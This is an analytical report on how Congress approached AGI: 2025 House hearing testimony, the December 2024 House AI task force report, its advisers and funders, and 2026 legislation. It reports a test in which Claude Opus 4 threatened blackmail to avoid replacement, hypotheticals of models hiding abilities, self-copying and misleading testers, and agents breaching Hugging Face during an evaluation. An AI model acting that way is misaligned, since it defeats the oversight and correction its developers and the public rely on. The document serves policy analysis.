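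Torres asked Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, whether the analogy was good. Clark thought it was partly wrong, because private companies had created the frontier of AI, but he said the wartime project had been right to put the essential resources inside the United States. For AI, he said, those resources were energy and computing power. He estimated that the industry would need 50 gigawatts of power by 2027, and when another member asked what was the most important thing the country was failing to do, he again named power. If Clark was right, the priority rating the commission proposed might have helped more than the funding.

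*Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2025) uses the term "powerful AI" rather than AGI and describes it as a country of geniuses in a data centre. Clark told members that companies might be able to build it by late 2026 or early 2027. This forecast was far more specific than any in the commission's report. His company had an interest in having people believe it, but he also risked being embarrassingly wrong within two years.

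Clark's evidence about control was an experiment in which Anthropic placed its model Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company and let it read emails implying that it would soon be replaced and that the executive responsible was having an affair. In some runs, Claude threatened to reveal the affair to avoid being replaced. Clark said that models from every major laboratory behaved similarly in tests, but that no one had seen this outside extreme experiments. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked whether he should be worried. Clark said no, because American companies do such research and publish it, but Dunn replied that he was not sure he felt a lot better.

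The blogger Zvi, in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, thought Clark had said many helpful things but had "constantly pulled back from the brink". The exchange with Dunn bears this out, since publishing a failure tells people about a problem without fixing it. Clark was blunter later, when he warned against letting a system that "very occasionally tries to blackmail you" design its own successor.

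Mark Beall, who had helped to launch the Pentagon's Joint AI Center and now worked for an advocacy group called the AI Policy Network, told the committee that there were two races. The first was with China for commercial and military advantage. The second was towards superintelligence, and he described it as "humanity against time" because people might lose control of such a system whoever built it. The commission had treated these as a single race. Beall wanted to win the first through tighter chip controls and faster adoption of AI. For the second, he asked for a classified programme to measure the risks of weaponisation and loss of control, and for narrow talks with China if uncontrollable systems seemed imminent. Hawley and Blumenthal proposed a similar testing programme three months later.

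Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked what red line China must not cross. Beall put it at an AGI-level system that could build its own successors, a threshold that would apply just as well to an American laboratory.

The third witness, defence strategist Thomas Mahnken, made no forecast about AGI and stressed how uncertain the whole competition was. He said controls on nuclear technology had worked fairly well because they covered a well-defined set of materials and know-how that few people possessed. AI is much harder to confine in that way, which is another weakness in the Manhattan Project comparison.

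The witnesses disagreed most clearly about speed. Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican who thought the testimony had "scared the hell out of many of these committee members", asked whether safety would slow the country down. Clark said there had been no trade-off so far, and compared safety research to seat belts and airbags, which had helped to sell cars. Mahnken said safety would "absolutely" slow the country down, and feared that Americans would hold themselves back by worrying about what might go wrong. Clark's comparison works less well for loss of control over AI than for faults that customers care about, because much of the harm would fall on people who had never bought the product.

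Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the committee's senior Democrat, gave the longest statement on AGI. He played a clip from *The Matrix* and defined AGI as AI that meets or exceeds human capabilities and "can take action without human intervention". He claimed that China was making an "all-out push to dominate AGI", but offered no more evidence than the commission had. Unlike the commission, he wanted no AI released, American or Chinese, until people knew it was safe. He was working on an AGI Safety Act that would require AGI to be aligned with human values and to obey the laws that apply to humans. Such a law might keep an unsafe product off the market, but it could not supply the alignment method that developers lacked.

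Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether loss of control by any country, including the United States, could produce an independent AGI that the whole world would have to contend with. The commission had left this question out. Her five minutes had run out, so she asked the witnesses to answer in writing.

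## The House task force report of December 2024

The House task force delivered its report on 17 December 2024, four weeks after the US-China commission had asked Congress to fund a race to AGI. The term AGI does not appear in the report's glossary of 11 terms, its appendix on the difficulty of defining AI, or its list of 15 areas for future exploration.

AGI's absence from the list is the hardest to explain. Insurance Journal's *US House Task Force Releases 'Blueprint' for Federal AI Responsibility* (2024) reports that the members acknowledged their report was "not the final word on AI" and that they had not fully explored many significant issues. The list was the obvious place for such issues. Including AGI would not have committed anyone to a date or a policy, and the four senators had already asked committees to define AGI and estimate its likelihood.

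The Center for AI Policy, which had harshly criticized the senators' roadmap, claimed that the word "catastrophic" appears only once in the House report, in a footnote. A low count is weak evidence by itself, because legislators can plan for very powerful systems without using any of the usual words, as task force leader Jay Obernolte did in the draft bill he published with Lori Trahan in 2026. But none of the report's 15 chapters is specifically about the most advanced models. The closest, on open and closed systems, is mostly about whether developers should be free to publish their models.

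The task force's 24 members consulted more than 100 experts over almost a year and produced 66 key findings. Most accounts, including the Computing Research Association's *Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Releases Wide-Ranging Policy Report* (2024), put the number of recommendations at 89, but the American National Standards Institute's *House AI Task Force Report Offers Recommendations for AI Policy* (2024) gives 85.

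### Seven principles

The task force based its analysis on seven principles. The assumptions in the last column of the table are an interpretation, since the members did not state them.

| Principle | Advice to legislators | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Identify AI issue novelty | Ask whether a problem is new or existing law already covers it | New problems will be recognisable in time |
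| Promote AI innovation | Help the United States keep its lead | More capable AI is worth having |
| Protect against AI risks and harms | Guard against both accidents and misuse | Safeguards can keep up with the systems |
| Empower government with AI | Have agencies adopt AI responsibly | Agencies can supervise what they adopt |
| Affirm a sectoral regulatory structure | Leave AI to the regulators of each field | Most risks arise where people use AI |
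| Take an incremental approach | Legislate in steps and revise | There will be time for the next step |
| Keep humans at the center of AI policy | Put people's interests and freedom first | People will still be in charge |

The principle of *issue novelty* is good and would probably help anyone who wanted Congress to take AGI seriously. Suppose a bank's lending model turns down black applicants more often than equally creditworthy white ones. Discrimination in lending was illegal long before banks had such models, so Congress may need to give regulators better tools but has little reason to create a new offence. Fraud with a cloned voice is a mixed case, because the crime is old but AI makes it much cheaper to commit. A system that hides its abilities from its developers and copies itself to another company's servers is new in almost every respect. No existing regulator deals with it, and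 the law on defective products was not written for a product that resists recall. If the members had applied their own test to loss of control, they would have had a strong argument for new legislation.

Legislators can easily use the test to sort problems that have already occurred. It is less helpful for future problems, because whether they are novel depends on what AI will be able to do when they arise.

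Two philosophies define the task force's report, sectoral regulation and incrementalism, according to Route Fifty's *House AI Task Force recommends sector-specific regs in final report* (2024). The main argument for sectoral regulation is expertise. The Food and Drug Administration knows how a faulty device injures a patient, and a new AI agency would take years to learn this. Sectoral regulation also places the regulatory burden on the uses that could cause harm, so a model that sorts holiday photographs does not need the same scrutiny as one that reads X-rays.

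The approach works however fast AI progresses, as long as each danger falls within some regulator's field. General-purpose models fit it badly. A single model might help a doctor with a diagnosis, a programmer with a database and a novice with a pathogen, and its developer has to decide how to train it before anyone knows which of these people will use it. The medical regulator can bar hospitals from using the model, but it has no obvious power over the training. Mazie Hirono raised a similar difficulty with IBM's witness in May 2023. AGI would widen this gap, because the danger that Bengio and Russell described could arise inside the developer's laboratory, before the system had entered any sector.

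Incrementalism depends much more directly on how fast AI advances. At a press conference on the report, Obernolte warned against assuming that Congress knew enough about AI to finish regulating it with "one big bill", and NetChoice, a trade association for online businesses, quoted him with approval. Few people had proposed to settle everything in one bill, so his warning is easy to agree with. It is harder to decide how long each step can take. The next Congress, for which Kudrin and colleagues saw the report as a starting point, ends in January 2027. If "powerful AI" arrives by late 2026 or early 2027, as Jack Clark forecast, the first step would have to become law before that Congress ended, and there might not be time for a second. Gary Marcus's guess of 50 years would give Congress time to take twenty steps and correct most of them.

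The members did not choose between forecasts like these, but an incremental policy relies on the slower forecasts being right unless it includes some way to speed up.

### "We do not know what we do not know"

The task force gave a good reason for its caution, saying that "we do not know what we do not know".

The best argument is that legislators who regulate a fast-moving technology tend to write rules that fit an older version of it. Romney and his colleagues wanted to license only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In September 2024, five months after they published their framework, OpenAI released o1, which improves its answers by doing more computation after the user asks a question. A threshold based only on training computation does not count this. If Congress had enacted the framework that spring, officials would have been defending a threshold that was already a worse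 guide to capability than when the senators chose it. Congress also finds it difficult to repeal laws, partly because companies that have paid to comply with a rule acquire an interest in keeping it.

The EU's AI Act is another example. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, with most duties sorted by how people use a system. ChatGPT came out the next year, and in 2023 negotiators had to work out separate rules for general-purpose models. This history gives some support to NetChoice, which contrasts the task force's humility with the "hubris" of other governments. But it also counts against the task force's sectoral approach. The part of the European proposal that held up worst was the assumption that one could regulate AI use by use, which is close to the assumption behind sectoral regulation.

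The members also had no expert consensus to adopt. A year earlier, Ng and Bourgon had given senators opposite views on extinction risk. A legislator who can't tell which of them is right has a decent reason not to impose a licensing regime that only makes sense if Bourgon is right.

Ignorance is a reason to find out more and to prepare for several outcomes, but the phrase can be an excuse for doing neither. Some of the important gaps in knowledge had already been identified by December 2024. Senators had heard sworn testimony that nobody knew how to make a very capable system reliably pursue its developers' goals, or when such a system would exist. Congress could have ordered a study, required the largest developers to report serious incidents, or asked an agency to watch for particular abilities. Omaar, who thought talk of extinction was overblown, had proposed an institute to do roughly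 the last of these.

The members were also selectively humble about predicting AI's future. Their energy chapter called for the country to start planning the power stations and transmission lines that AI would need. That is sensible, because a transmission line can take a decade to build and work has to begin before the demand arrives. But it means acting on a forecast of AI's growth, and a forecast good enough to justify a power line also justifies asking what all that power might produce. Bengio had likewise argued for starting safety research early, because he thought it would take a long time.

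Humility therefore supports the task force's refusal to write a comprehensive law. It is a much weaker explanation for leaving AGI off a list of questions for later, since humility would be a reason to include it.

### What four chapters assume about AI

In the national security chapter, the members found that adversaries were adopting AI for military purposes and that the United States had to keep its lead. They recommended congressional oversight of military AI and autonomous weapons policy, more AI training at the Pentagon, and international cooperation on military uses. All of this assumes that AI is something armed forces acquire and operate, and that the main danger is a rival acquiring more of it. The US-China commission made the same assumption but drew a far more dramatic conclusion.

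The House report takes a narrower view than the senators did in May, when they imagined an AI system so powerful that the government would classify it like a nuclear weapon design. Continued oversight of autonomous weapons would help commanders keep control of drones, but it would not help with a model that misleads its developers during testing, since that model may never be used in a weapon.

The research and standards chapter is probably the most useful to someone worried about AGI, though that was not its purpose. The members supported federal funding for basic research, better ways to evaluate AI systems, and the American tradition of voluntary, industry-led standards. ANSI, whose members write many such standards, was pleased with how much attention the chapter gave them. The senators had wanted rules that take effect at a given capability but lacked the tests for them. If researchers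 learn to measure what models can do, a later Congress could write such rules.

Voluntary standards depend on companies wanting to comply. Companies often do, because customers and insurers prefer products that meet a standard. But customers can't easily tell whether a developer has checked its model for a tendency to deceive, and a developer racing competitors has reason to rush that check. The chapter also assumes that measurement has time to mature. General research funding makes models more capable as well as easier to measure, which was also a problem with the roadmap.

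The task force saw the workforce problem mainly as a shortage of skills. It wanted more science and mathematics teaching, wider AI literacy, and help for schoolteachers. It also wanted Congress to watch how labour law works as employers adopt AI. A child who started kindergarten in September 2025 will leave high school in 2038. Anyone who funds that child's AI education is assuming that many jobs in the late 2030s will still require people to learn to work with AI, which is plausible if AI remains a tool that makes skilled people more productive.

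AGI would undermine this reliance on retraining, because a system that can do most cognitive work can also do most of the new work that retraining prepares people for. The pressing questions would then be about income and ownership. The senators' roadmap came closer to addressing these questions in its workforce items. In the House leaders' announcement, *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report* (Office of Hakeem Jeffries, 2024), Speaker Johnson said that AI could "rapidly transform our economy and national security". But the task force's plan depends on today's kindergarten classes, which does not suggest much urgency about the economy.

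The chapter on *open and closed systems* has the clearest statement about capability. The developer of an open model publishes its weights, so anyone can download, run and change it. The task force found that open models encourage innovation and competition, and saw little evidence at the time to justify restricting them. The Commerce Department's telecommunications agency had reached a similar conclusion in July 2024, but it also proposed that the government continuously collect evidence, set risk thresholds in advance, and be ready to restrict models that crossed them. The task force favoured continued monitoring but didn't set a level at which its advice would change.

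That matters more for open models than for closed ones, because nobody can recall an open model after its release. If a company finds that its closed model helps people break into hospitals, it can add safeguards or switch the model off within hours. People who download an open model's weights can remove the developer's safeguards.

### Cyberattacks, "largely speculative" in 2024

In the same chapter, the members wrote that advanced cyberattacks with AI "remain largely speculative". This was a defensible description of the public evidence in December 2024. Models at the time could help with phishing emails and solve some of the puzzles that security students practise on, but they tended to fail partway through multi-stage attacks.

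This stopped being true within sixteen months. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. One test simulated a 32-step attack on a company's network, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts, which no model had done before. In May the institute reported that the newest models were improving at cyber tasks even faster than its earlier trend had suggested.

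The simulated network had no staff trying to detect and expel the intruder, so success there does not show that a model could break into a well-defended bank's network. Mythos Preview was also a closed model, while the chapter was about open ones. That difference matters but may not last, since open models have usually caught up with the best closed models within about a year. And in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a real company, during an evaluation.

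The members could hardly have foreseen these results in detail, but they could have written advice that allowed for them without making a forecast. For example, they could have asked Congress to reconsider open models once an independent tester found that a model could carry out a network attack unaided. A Congress that relied on the chapter in the summer of 2026 would have been using an out-of-date description, and nothing in the advice would have indicated this.

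In a separate passage on synthetic content, such as faked images and voices, the members advised Congress to address demonstrable harms rather than speculative ones. This is good advice for synthetic content, since Congress can learn from the many actual victims of deepfakes, and a broad ban on synthetic images could cover satire and film-making. The members did not extend the advice to bioweapons or loss of control, where the first demonstrated harm could be a disaster, so it is not a rejection of all concern about AGI, though it can read like one out of context.

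### Reactions

Business and free-market groups liked the report. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Applauds Bipartisan House Task Force Report on AI* (2024) said the report's findings matched the Chamber's call for a "sector-specific, risk-based approach". The Chamber had said something similar about the senators' roadmap. Reason Foundation's *House task force seeks regulations that protect AI innovation* described the report as a wide-ranging framework for balancing innovation with safeguards.

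NetChoice's assessment was more mixed. It thought the members had done their research but saw "a few gaps", and it called the report far from a comprehensive blueprint. It also noted Obernolte's admission that protecting people and staying ahead in innovation are in tension. Obernolte was more candid on this point than Clark, who told another House committee six months later that there had been no trade-off so far.

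*Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report* (Iyer and Hendrix, 2024) collects fifteen responses, one of which praised the task force for rejecting "AI doom" scenarios. That gives the report's argument too much credit, although a reader who wanted Congress to ignore extinction risk would be satisfied whether the task force rejected the scenarios or just didn't discuss them. To reject such a scenario, the members would have had to say what is wrong with it, as Ng tried to do with his three probabilities. If the Center for AI Policy's count is right, they mostly left the subject alone.

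Safety advocates complained about the same omission. The Center for AI Policy's point about the footnote is a fair criticism of a document this long, especially one that includes a chapter on agriculture. The senators had given safety groups little more than an assignment for committees, but that assignment at least mentioned AGI.

The report gave civil rights groups more to respond to, including a whole chapter on civil rights and civil liberties. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law was among those that responded. In the chapter, the members warned that improper use of AI can break the law and deprive people of their rights, and they wanted people to check for flaws when AI plays a part in highly consequential decisions. A sectoral approach suits this kind of harm fairly well, because housing, lending and employment already have laws against discrimination and officials who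 enforce them. It works only if those officials have enough staff and technical knowledge, and at the 2023 hearing on licences Coons had doubted that they did. The members recommended giving sectoral regulators the tools and expertise they need, but had no money to provide for this.

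## The members, staff and advisers behind the two documents

The House task force met several people who take AGI seriously before publishing a report that leaves the subject out. Appendix II lists the experts by panel, and no panel has AGI or loss of control in its title. The panel on open models included Helen Toner, who told senators in September 2024 that AGI was an entirely serious goal for the leading companies, and Tim Fist, another AI policy researcher. The report cites their paper on how to define frontier AI. At roundtables, members also heard from Sam Altman, Jack Clark, Max Tegmark and Marc Andreessen, and from the heads of three other AI companies, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, Tom Siebel of C3 AI and Aidan Gomez of Cohere.

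The list shows whom the members could have asked about AGI, but not what anyone said. Tegmark probably mentioned it, though this is only an inference from the fact that he is best known in Washington for warning about it. The list rules out the simplest explanation for the omission, that the task force had no contact with anyone who worries about AGI.

The members did much of their early work in private. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who chaired the task force, said in Fox News' *House artificial intelligence task force chair talks goals, risks for AI* that he wanted members to feel free to ask questions that might expose "a little bit of hesitancy or ignorance". At the first meeting, he said, they raised deepfakes, unfair bias and intellectual property. They also discussed whether the country needed a broad licensing scheme or stronger sectoral regulators, so that question was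 still open in early 2024. The task force held 25 hearings and roundtables in ten months, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Leader Obernolte to Steer Policy Push in Incoming Congress* (2025).

### Obernolte on robots with red eyes

Obernolte finished a master's degree in AI in 1997 and ran a video game company for decades. He often pointed out that no other member of Congress had a graduate degree in the field. Colleagues deferred to him on AI, so his public statements are the best available guide to what the task force's leadership assumed.

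Obernolte's view of AI risk changed little between May 2023 and November 2024. On 16 May 2023, the day Altman first testified to the Senate, he dismissed "evil robots with red laser eyes" and a nuclear apocalypse started by sentient computers. He thought the real risks were "far more abstract, but still equally concerning" (Obernolte, 2023, *Digital data guardrails are the first step in regulating AI*). According to a Press Herald profile that year, he put data privacy, antitrust and AI's power to influence behaviour ahead of the "hypothetical notion" of AI ending humanity. In November 2024, a month before the House report came out, he told WTOP's *Road to Responsible AI* (2024) that the average American's idea of the worst case came from a *Terminator* film. His own "parade of horribles" was disinformation, threats to national security, breaches of privacy and cyber fraud.

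Obernolte's mockery is a good reply to the film version of the threat, but it doesn't answer Bengio or Russell, neither of whom had based his case on robots or on machines becoming conscious. They worried about a very competent system pursuing the wrong goal, which could do its damage from a data centre. Obernolte may well have had an answer to that concern.

He gave two other reasons for caution. He told Fox News that Congress had to be explicit about its goals before it could write rules, and that even experts had not yet laid those goals out clearly. That is sensible, though it is also a reason to commission the kind of AGI study the senators later suggested. The second reason was timing. About a month after the task force began, Fox News' *House AI task force chair signals push for legislative measures* quoted him as saying that medium-term and long-term threats "don't need to be acted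 on immediately". He wanted to start with AI-generated lies about election candidates.

In the same interview Obernolte called himself an "AI optimist" and predicted that higher productivity would lower the price of groceries and petrol. He also said that companies were spending hundreds of millions of dollars to train language models, that the price would go up "exponentially", and that nobody would invest that much if the rules changed with every election. He did not ask what companies expected to get for their money, though several were saying openly that they expected AGI.

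To show that the United States already regulated AI, Obernolte told WTOP that the Food and Drug Administration had processed more than a thousand applications involving AI and medical devices. He thought one couldn't come up with a use of AI "more consequential than a medical device" that makes clinical decisions or sits inside a patient's body. If that is the worst case, sectoral regulation is the right answer, because the responsible regulator already exists and is coping. But a faulty implant harms the people who have it, while a pathogen designed with AI could harm people who had never used the product. If such dangers are real, medical devices are among the milder risks.

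### Lieu and the extinction statement

Ted Lieu, the Democratic co-chair and one of three members of Congress with a computer science degree, sounded very different. In January 2023 he wrote that he was "freaked out by AI" (Office of Ted Lieu, 2023). His article, *I'm a Congressman Who Codes. A.I. Freaks Me Out*, opened with autonomous weapons roaming the streets, biased automated decisions and devastating cyberattacks. That August he told TIME that AI had already changed society as the steam engine did, and that within a few years it would become "a supersonic jet engine" with a personality.

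Lieu also signed the *Statement on AI Risk*, a one-sentence declaration that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published in May 2023. It calls for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio, Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis signed it too. The House report, which Lieu co-led, hardly mentions this risk.

Lieu's signature on the extinction statement may tell us less about his view of AGI than it seems to. He liked to sort dangerous AI into three "buckets": systems that could end the world, systems that could kill individual people, and systems that damage society. Beverly Hills Courier's *Rep. Lieu Sounds AI Warning Bell in BH Rotary Speech* (2023) reports that when he explained the first bucket to a Rotary club in August 2023, he talked about the Defense Department's automated weapons. A program that launches missiles on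 a false alarm could end civilisation without being intelligent. The extinction statement doesn't specify how AI might cause extinction, so someone who fears such a program could honestly sign it without fearing AGI. Lieu also thought Congress should leave most AI alone. In MeriTalk's *Rep. Lieu*, he compares the AI that lawmakers can ignore, such as smart toasters, to a large ocean, and the AI they can't ignore to a small lake.

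When the House report appeared, Lieu called it "only the first step" in the statement from the Office of Hakeem Jeffries, citing the rapid change in software and hardware. In June 2026 Lieu and two other Democrats said that Obernolte's discussion draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment", in the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy's *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026). The next month Lieu introduced a bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to shut them down, as his office announced in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026).

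This could mean that Lieu wanted more on extreme risk in 2024 but gave way to keep the report bipartisan. Or he may have changed his mind about the urgency, given how much happened in AI between December 2024 and the summer of 2026. His public statements are compatible with either explanation.

### The House staff

Alderucci, Stringer, McQuinn and Hsueh led the staff work on the House report. Committee staff also contributed, and Lieu thanked the staff both for running the task force and for "creating our report". Members of Congress rarely draft long documents themselves, and a temporary body has to rely on people whose permanent jobs are elsewhere.

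Their involvement may help explain the omission of AGI, though this too is an inference. Somebody who works for a committee on agriculture or small business knows that field and its laws and agencies. If twenty such people each contribute to a report on AI, it will probably have chapters on agriculture, small business and so on. AGI can be left out without anyone deciding to exclude it, because it isn't part of anyone's assignment unless a member or a lead staffer insists on adding a chapter.

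### The senators and their fellows

Schumer asked in his opening statement at the eighth forum how many breakthroughs stood between the world and superintelligent AI, which is good evidence that he took the possibility seriously. Rounds showed the same interest with his 2025 bill on AGI, but the bill came after the roadmap and he may have become interested in between. The roadmap is weaker evidence of what Heinrich and Young thought, because when four people sign one text, each has usually accepted some wording they would not have chosen.

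The dispute over who advised them began on 13 October 2023, a month after the first forum. In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Politico reported that the funder Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money came mainly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy had in effect created in 2022. Open Philanthropy was closely aligned with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good per dollar and worries a great deal about AI causing human extinction.

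Heinrich, Rounds and Young each had a Horizon fellow. Photographs from the first Insight Forum showed at least two of the fellows in the room, from Rounds's and Heinrich's offices. Blumenthal, the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee also had Horizon fellows, and Blumenthal's had come straight from OpenAI.

Heinrich's spokesperson said that the senator "is the decider" of his policy and that senior aides always supervised his fellow. Young's spokesperson said that his fellow specialised in biosecurity and had "limited involvement" in AI. Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether his fellow was helping with the plan for AI licences, and Rounds's did not respond. The House Science Committee said its fellow worked under policy staff on the committee's own priorities, including innovation and competitiveness.

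Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, answered that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals". He said that Horizon did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk or direct anyone to a particular congressional office. But Politico had found a document from August 2022 in which Open Philanthropy said the programme would consider people who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks". Open Philanthropy also said there that it valued ideological diversity and did not expect any particular worldview. These statements suggest that the programme would tend to attract people worried about catastrophe, but did not require applicants to share that worry. Zwetsloot also blamed the shortage of technical expertise in Congress, and hoped that fellowships like his would one day be unnecessary.

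Some critics objected to the arrangement regardless of what the fellows believed. A 1970 law lets non-profits pay people to work in Congress, but Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, thought that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has an interest. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the House's ethics office, wanted "full disclosure" of where fellows came from. Both requests are reasonable. Fortune (2023) overstated the problem by describing the influence as covert, because Horizon listed its fellows on its website, with biographies, although voters would have had to know that Horizon existed to look there.

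The sharper accusation was about money. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had joined a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. Deborah Raji, the Berkeley researcher at the first forum, feared that fellows would promote licences only a few large companies could obtain. Mike Levine, speaking for Open Philanthropy, replied that rules aimed at the most powerful models would burden those large companies and spare smaller ones. Who is right depends on the threshold. A licence for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would not have applied to any start-up in 2023, but one for anything as capable as GPT-4, which Hawley and Blumenthal proposed, would reach more small firms each year as that capability became cheaper. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic back into philanthropy. Jack Clark, Anthropic's own head of policy, had come out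 against licensing in June 2023 because it looked "like picking winners", which counts against the idea that the purpose was to enrich Anthropic through licences.

### The industry's fellows and lobbyists

In September 2023 six scientists began year-long Senate fellowships under the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia gave the programme substantial support. Akin Gump's *Senator Offices Appoint Technical AI Advisors* (2023) lists Heinrich's and Rounds's offices among the hosts and notes that some of the six had worked at companies including Microsoft, Meta and Google. So during the forums, two of the four senators who wrote the roadmap each had one adviser paid for by people who fear AI and another from a programme that AI companies supported. Anyone who attributes a passage in the roadmap to one of these advisers has to explain why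 the other didn't prevent it.

The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that Open Philanthropy's initial grant to Horizon was $2.9 million and that Good Ventures, another of Moskovitz's organisations, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. Among think tanks, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, where Toner worked, received $97 million in two grants, and the RAND Corporation received more than $15 million in the spring of 2023. Both think tanks said that donors had no say in their conclusions.

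Federal disclosures show that OpenAI's lobbying spending rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic's from $280,000 to $720,000. Good Ventures' 2023 gift to Horizon was more than four times what the two companies together spent on lobbying in 2024. But both companies were small players compared with Meta, which spent about $24 million on lobbying on all subjects in 2024. The number of companies lobbying on AI rose from 458 to 648 that year. Comparing the gift with lobbying spending is also rough because the money buys different things. A lobbyist asks for a meeting with a senator's staff, while a fellow is part of that staff for a year but works for the senator. Horizon's budget also covered people in agencies and think tanks who did not work on legislation.

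### Comparing the claims with the texts

People with money and access could have shaped a document. One way to find out whether they did is to compare the document with what they wanted it to say. The second column of the table lists what each group wanted, as inferred from its public statements.

| Whose view | What it would have produced | Senate roadmap | House report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisers worried about catastrophe | Licences or limits for the strongest models, and a plan for loss of control | AGI left to committees, a framework for testing, no licences | No treatment of AGI, no licences |
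| Altman, as he testified in 2023 | An agency to license models above a set capability | Absent | Absent |
| Companies that want money and few duties | Public funding, voluntary standards | $32 billion a year, few obligations | Research funding, voluntary standards |
| Critics focused on present harms | Binding tests for bias | 18 items on high-impact uses, few obligations | A chapter on civil rights, help for existing regulators |
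| Obernolte | Sectoral rules, one step at a time | Interest in a capabilities-based regime instead | Two of the seven principles |

The first row is strong evidence against the idea that safety-funded fellows captured the roadmap. If they had, they would surely have got more than about 130 words on AGI and at least one recommendation on loss of control. The test is too crude to detect a smaller influence, though. Without the fellows, the roadmap might have had no item on AGI, but it might also have included one anyway, since in June 2023 Schumer had announced a session on "doomsday scenarios", and Bengio, Russell and Bourgon had all mentioned AGI in their statements to the forums. Attributing the bullet point to a fellow in Rounds's office is a guess, because it has so many possible sources.

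The same network's influence is easier to trace in other documents. Jeff Alstott, an information scientist at RAND, wrote in an April 2023 email that he had shared a detailed licensing proposal with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. In September he testified to a Senate subcommittee about existential risks from AI, especially biological ones. Mitt Romney said afterwards that testimony from Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Seven months later Romney and three colleagues published a framework that matched Alstott's advice, with licences and safeguards against biological weapons. No comparable link between advice and text is visible for the roadmap.

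Altman's case shows that suspicion of "the AI industry" is too broad. He asked for licences, Clark opposed them, and Andreessen's firm thought they would crush start-ups. All three met the House task force, but they could not all have prevailed. The position that did best, public money with voluntary standards, was acceptable to nearly every company, and many members of both parties already believed in it. Obernolte worried that over-regulation would hurt "two guys trying to start the next Google in a garage", and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat on the task force, shared his dislike of the European Union's approach. Lobbyists who asked these members for what they already wanted to give would look very influential, even if they changed no one's mind.

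Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, had given Politico a different prediction. He thought Congress would pay attention to AI only once, and feared that talk of extinction would draw that attention away from existing harms. The roadmap disappointed him when it appeared seven months later, but not because AGI had displaced bias. It gave far more space to high-impact uses than to AGI, and more to spending on innovation than to either. The House report gave AGI so little space that it could hardly have displaced other topics.

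Obernolte's row is the closest match. The House report follows the views he had been giving reporters since 2023, including his preference for sectoral regulation and the low priority he gave distant threats. A chair can shape a report in many ways, such as choosing the panels and approving the outline. But Darrell Issa, a California Republican on the task force, told Bloomberg Government that Obernolte did not "push his conclusions" and encouraged colleagues to learn for themselves. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who rarely agrees with Issa, called the atmosphere "pretty collaborative". Perhaps Obernolte persuaded them, or perhaps most of the 24 members already thought much as he did. After the report came out, Obernolte described it to the same reporter as "a giant to-do list for future Congresses". The urgent items he named were wider access to AI resources for researchers and entrepreneurs,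 and sexually explicit deepfakes.

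## The defence law and House AI bills of 2025 and 2026

The four senators asked committees in May 2024 to define AGI, assess how likely and how dangerous it was, and build policy on the answers. By December 2026 Congress had only delegated part of this work. Section 1535 of the defence act for fiscal year 2026 directs Pentagon officials to assess AGI's likelihood and dangers and to develop policy, but not to define it. In the House, Jay Obernolte, whose task force had left AGI out of its report, also left the term out of the bills he was writing about very powerful AI.

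### What the defence act ordered

Section 1535 omits the definition of AGI that appeared in Rounds's bill, so the steering committee will have to choose its own or work without one. Without a definition, officials could start work at once, but they may then disagree about whether a given model is close enough to AGI for their policy to apply.

According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the committee must also forecast AI development, assess adversaries' progress, analyse the threats and write policies to reduce the risks. This is close to the assessment the senators wanted, except that they wanted Congress to do it for the whole country. The committee is a panel of senior defence officials who will study what DefenseScoop called the military implications of AGI. They have little reason to ask what AGI would do to employment or whether American companies should build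 it at all.

Congress told the Pentagon to set up the committee by 1 April 2026 and required the committee to meet every quarter and report by 31 January 2027. A committee that started on the last permitted day would hold about four meetings before reporting. The Congress that ordered the report ends four weeks before the deadline.

Neighbouring sections cover the AI that the Pentagon already buys. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), Section 1533 creates a team to set standards for testing AI models and their security, and Section 1534 creates a task force to build "sandboxes", isolated computing environments for experiments. According to Lawfare, Section 6601 has the National Security Agency write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by other states. The testing team's results could help the steering committee by showing how quickly real systems were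 improving.

### From the House report to the June 2026 draft

On 4 June 2026, about a year and a half after the House report, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Two more Republicans and two more Democrats joined them (Roll Call, 2026). The 269-page draft is almost as long as the House report, and much of it follows from that report, including money for teachers, scholarships and shared computing power for researchers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan credits the task force by name once, for a section on AI literacy.

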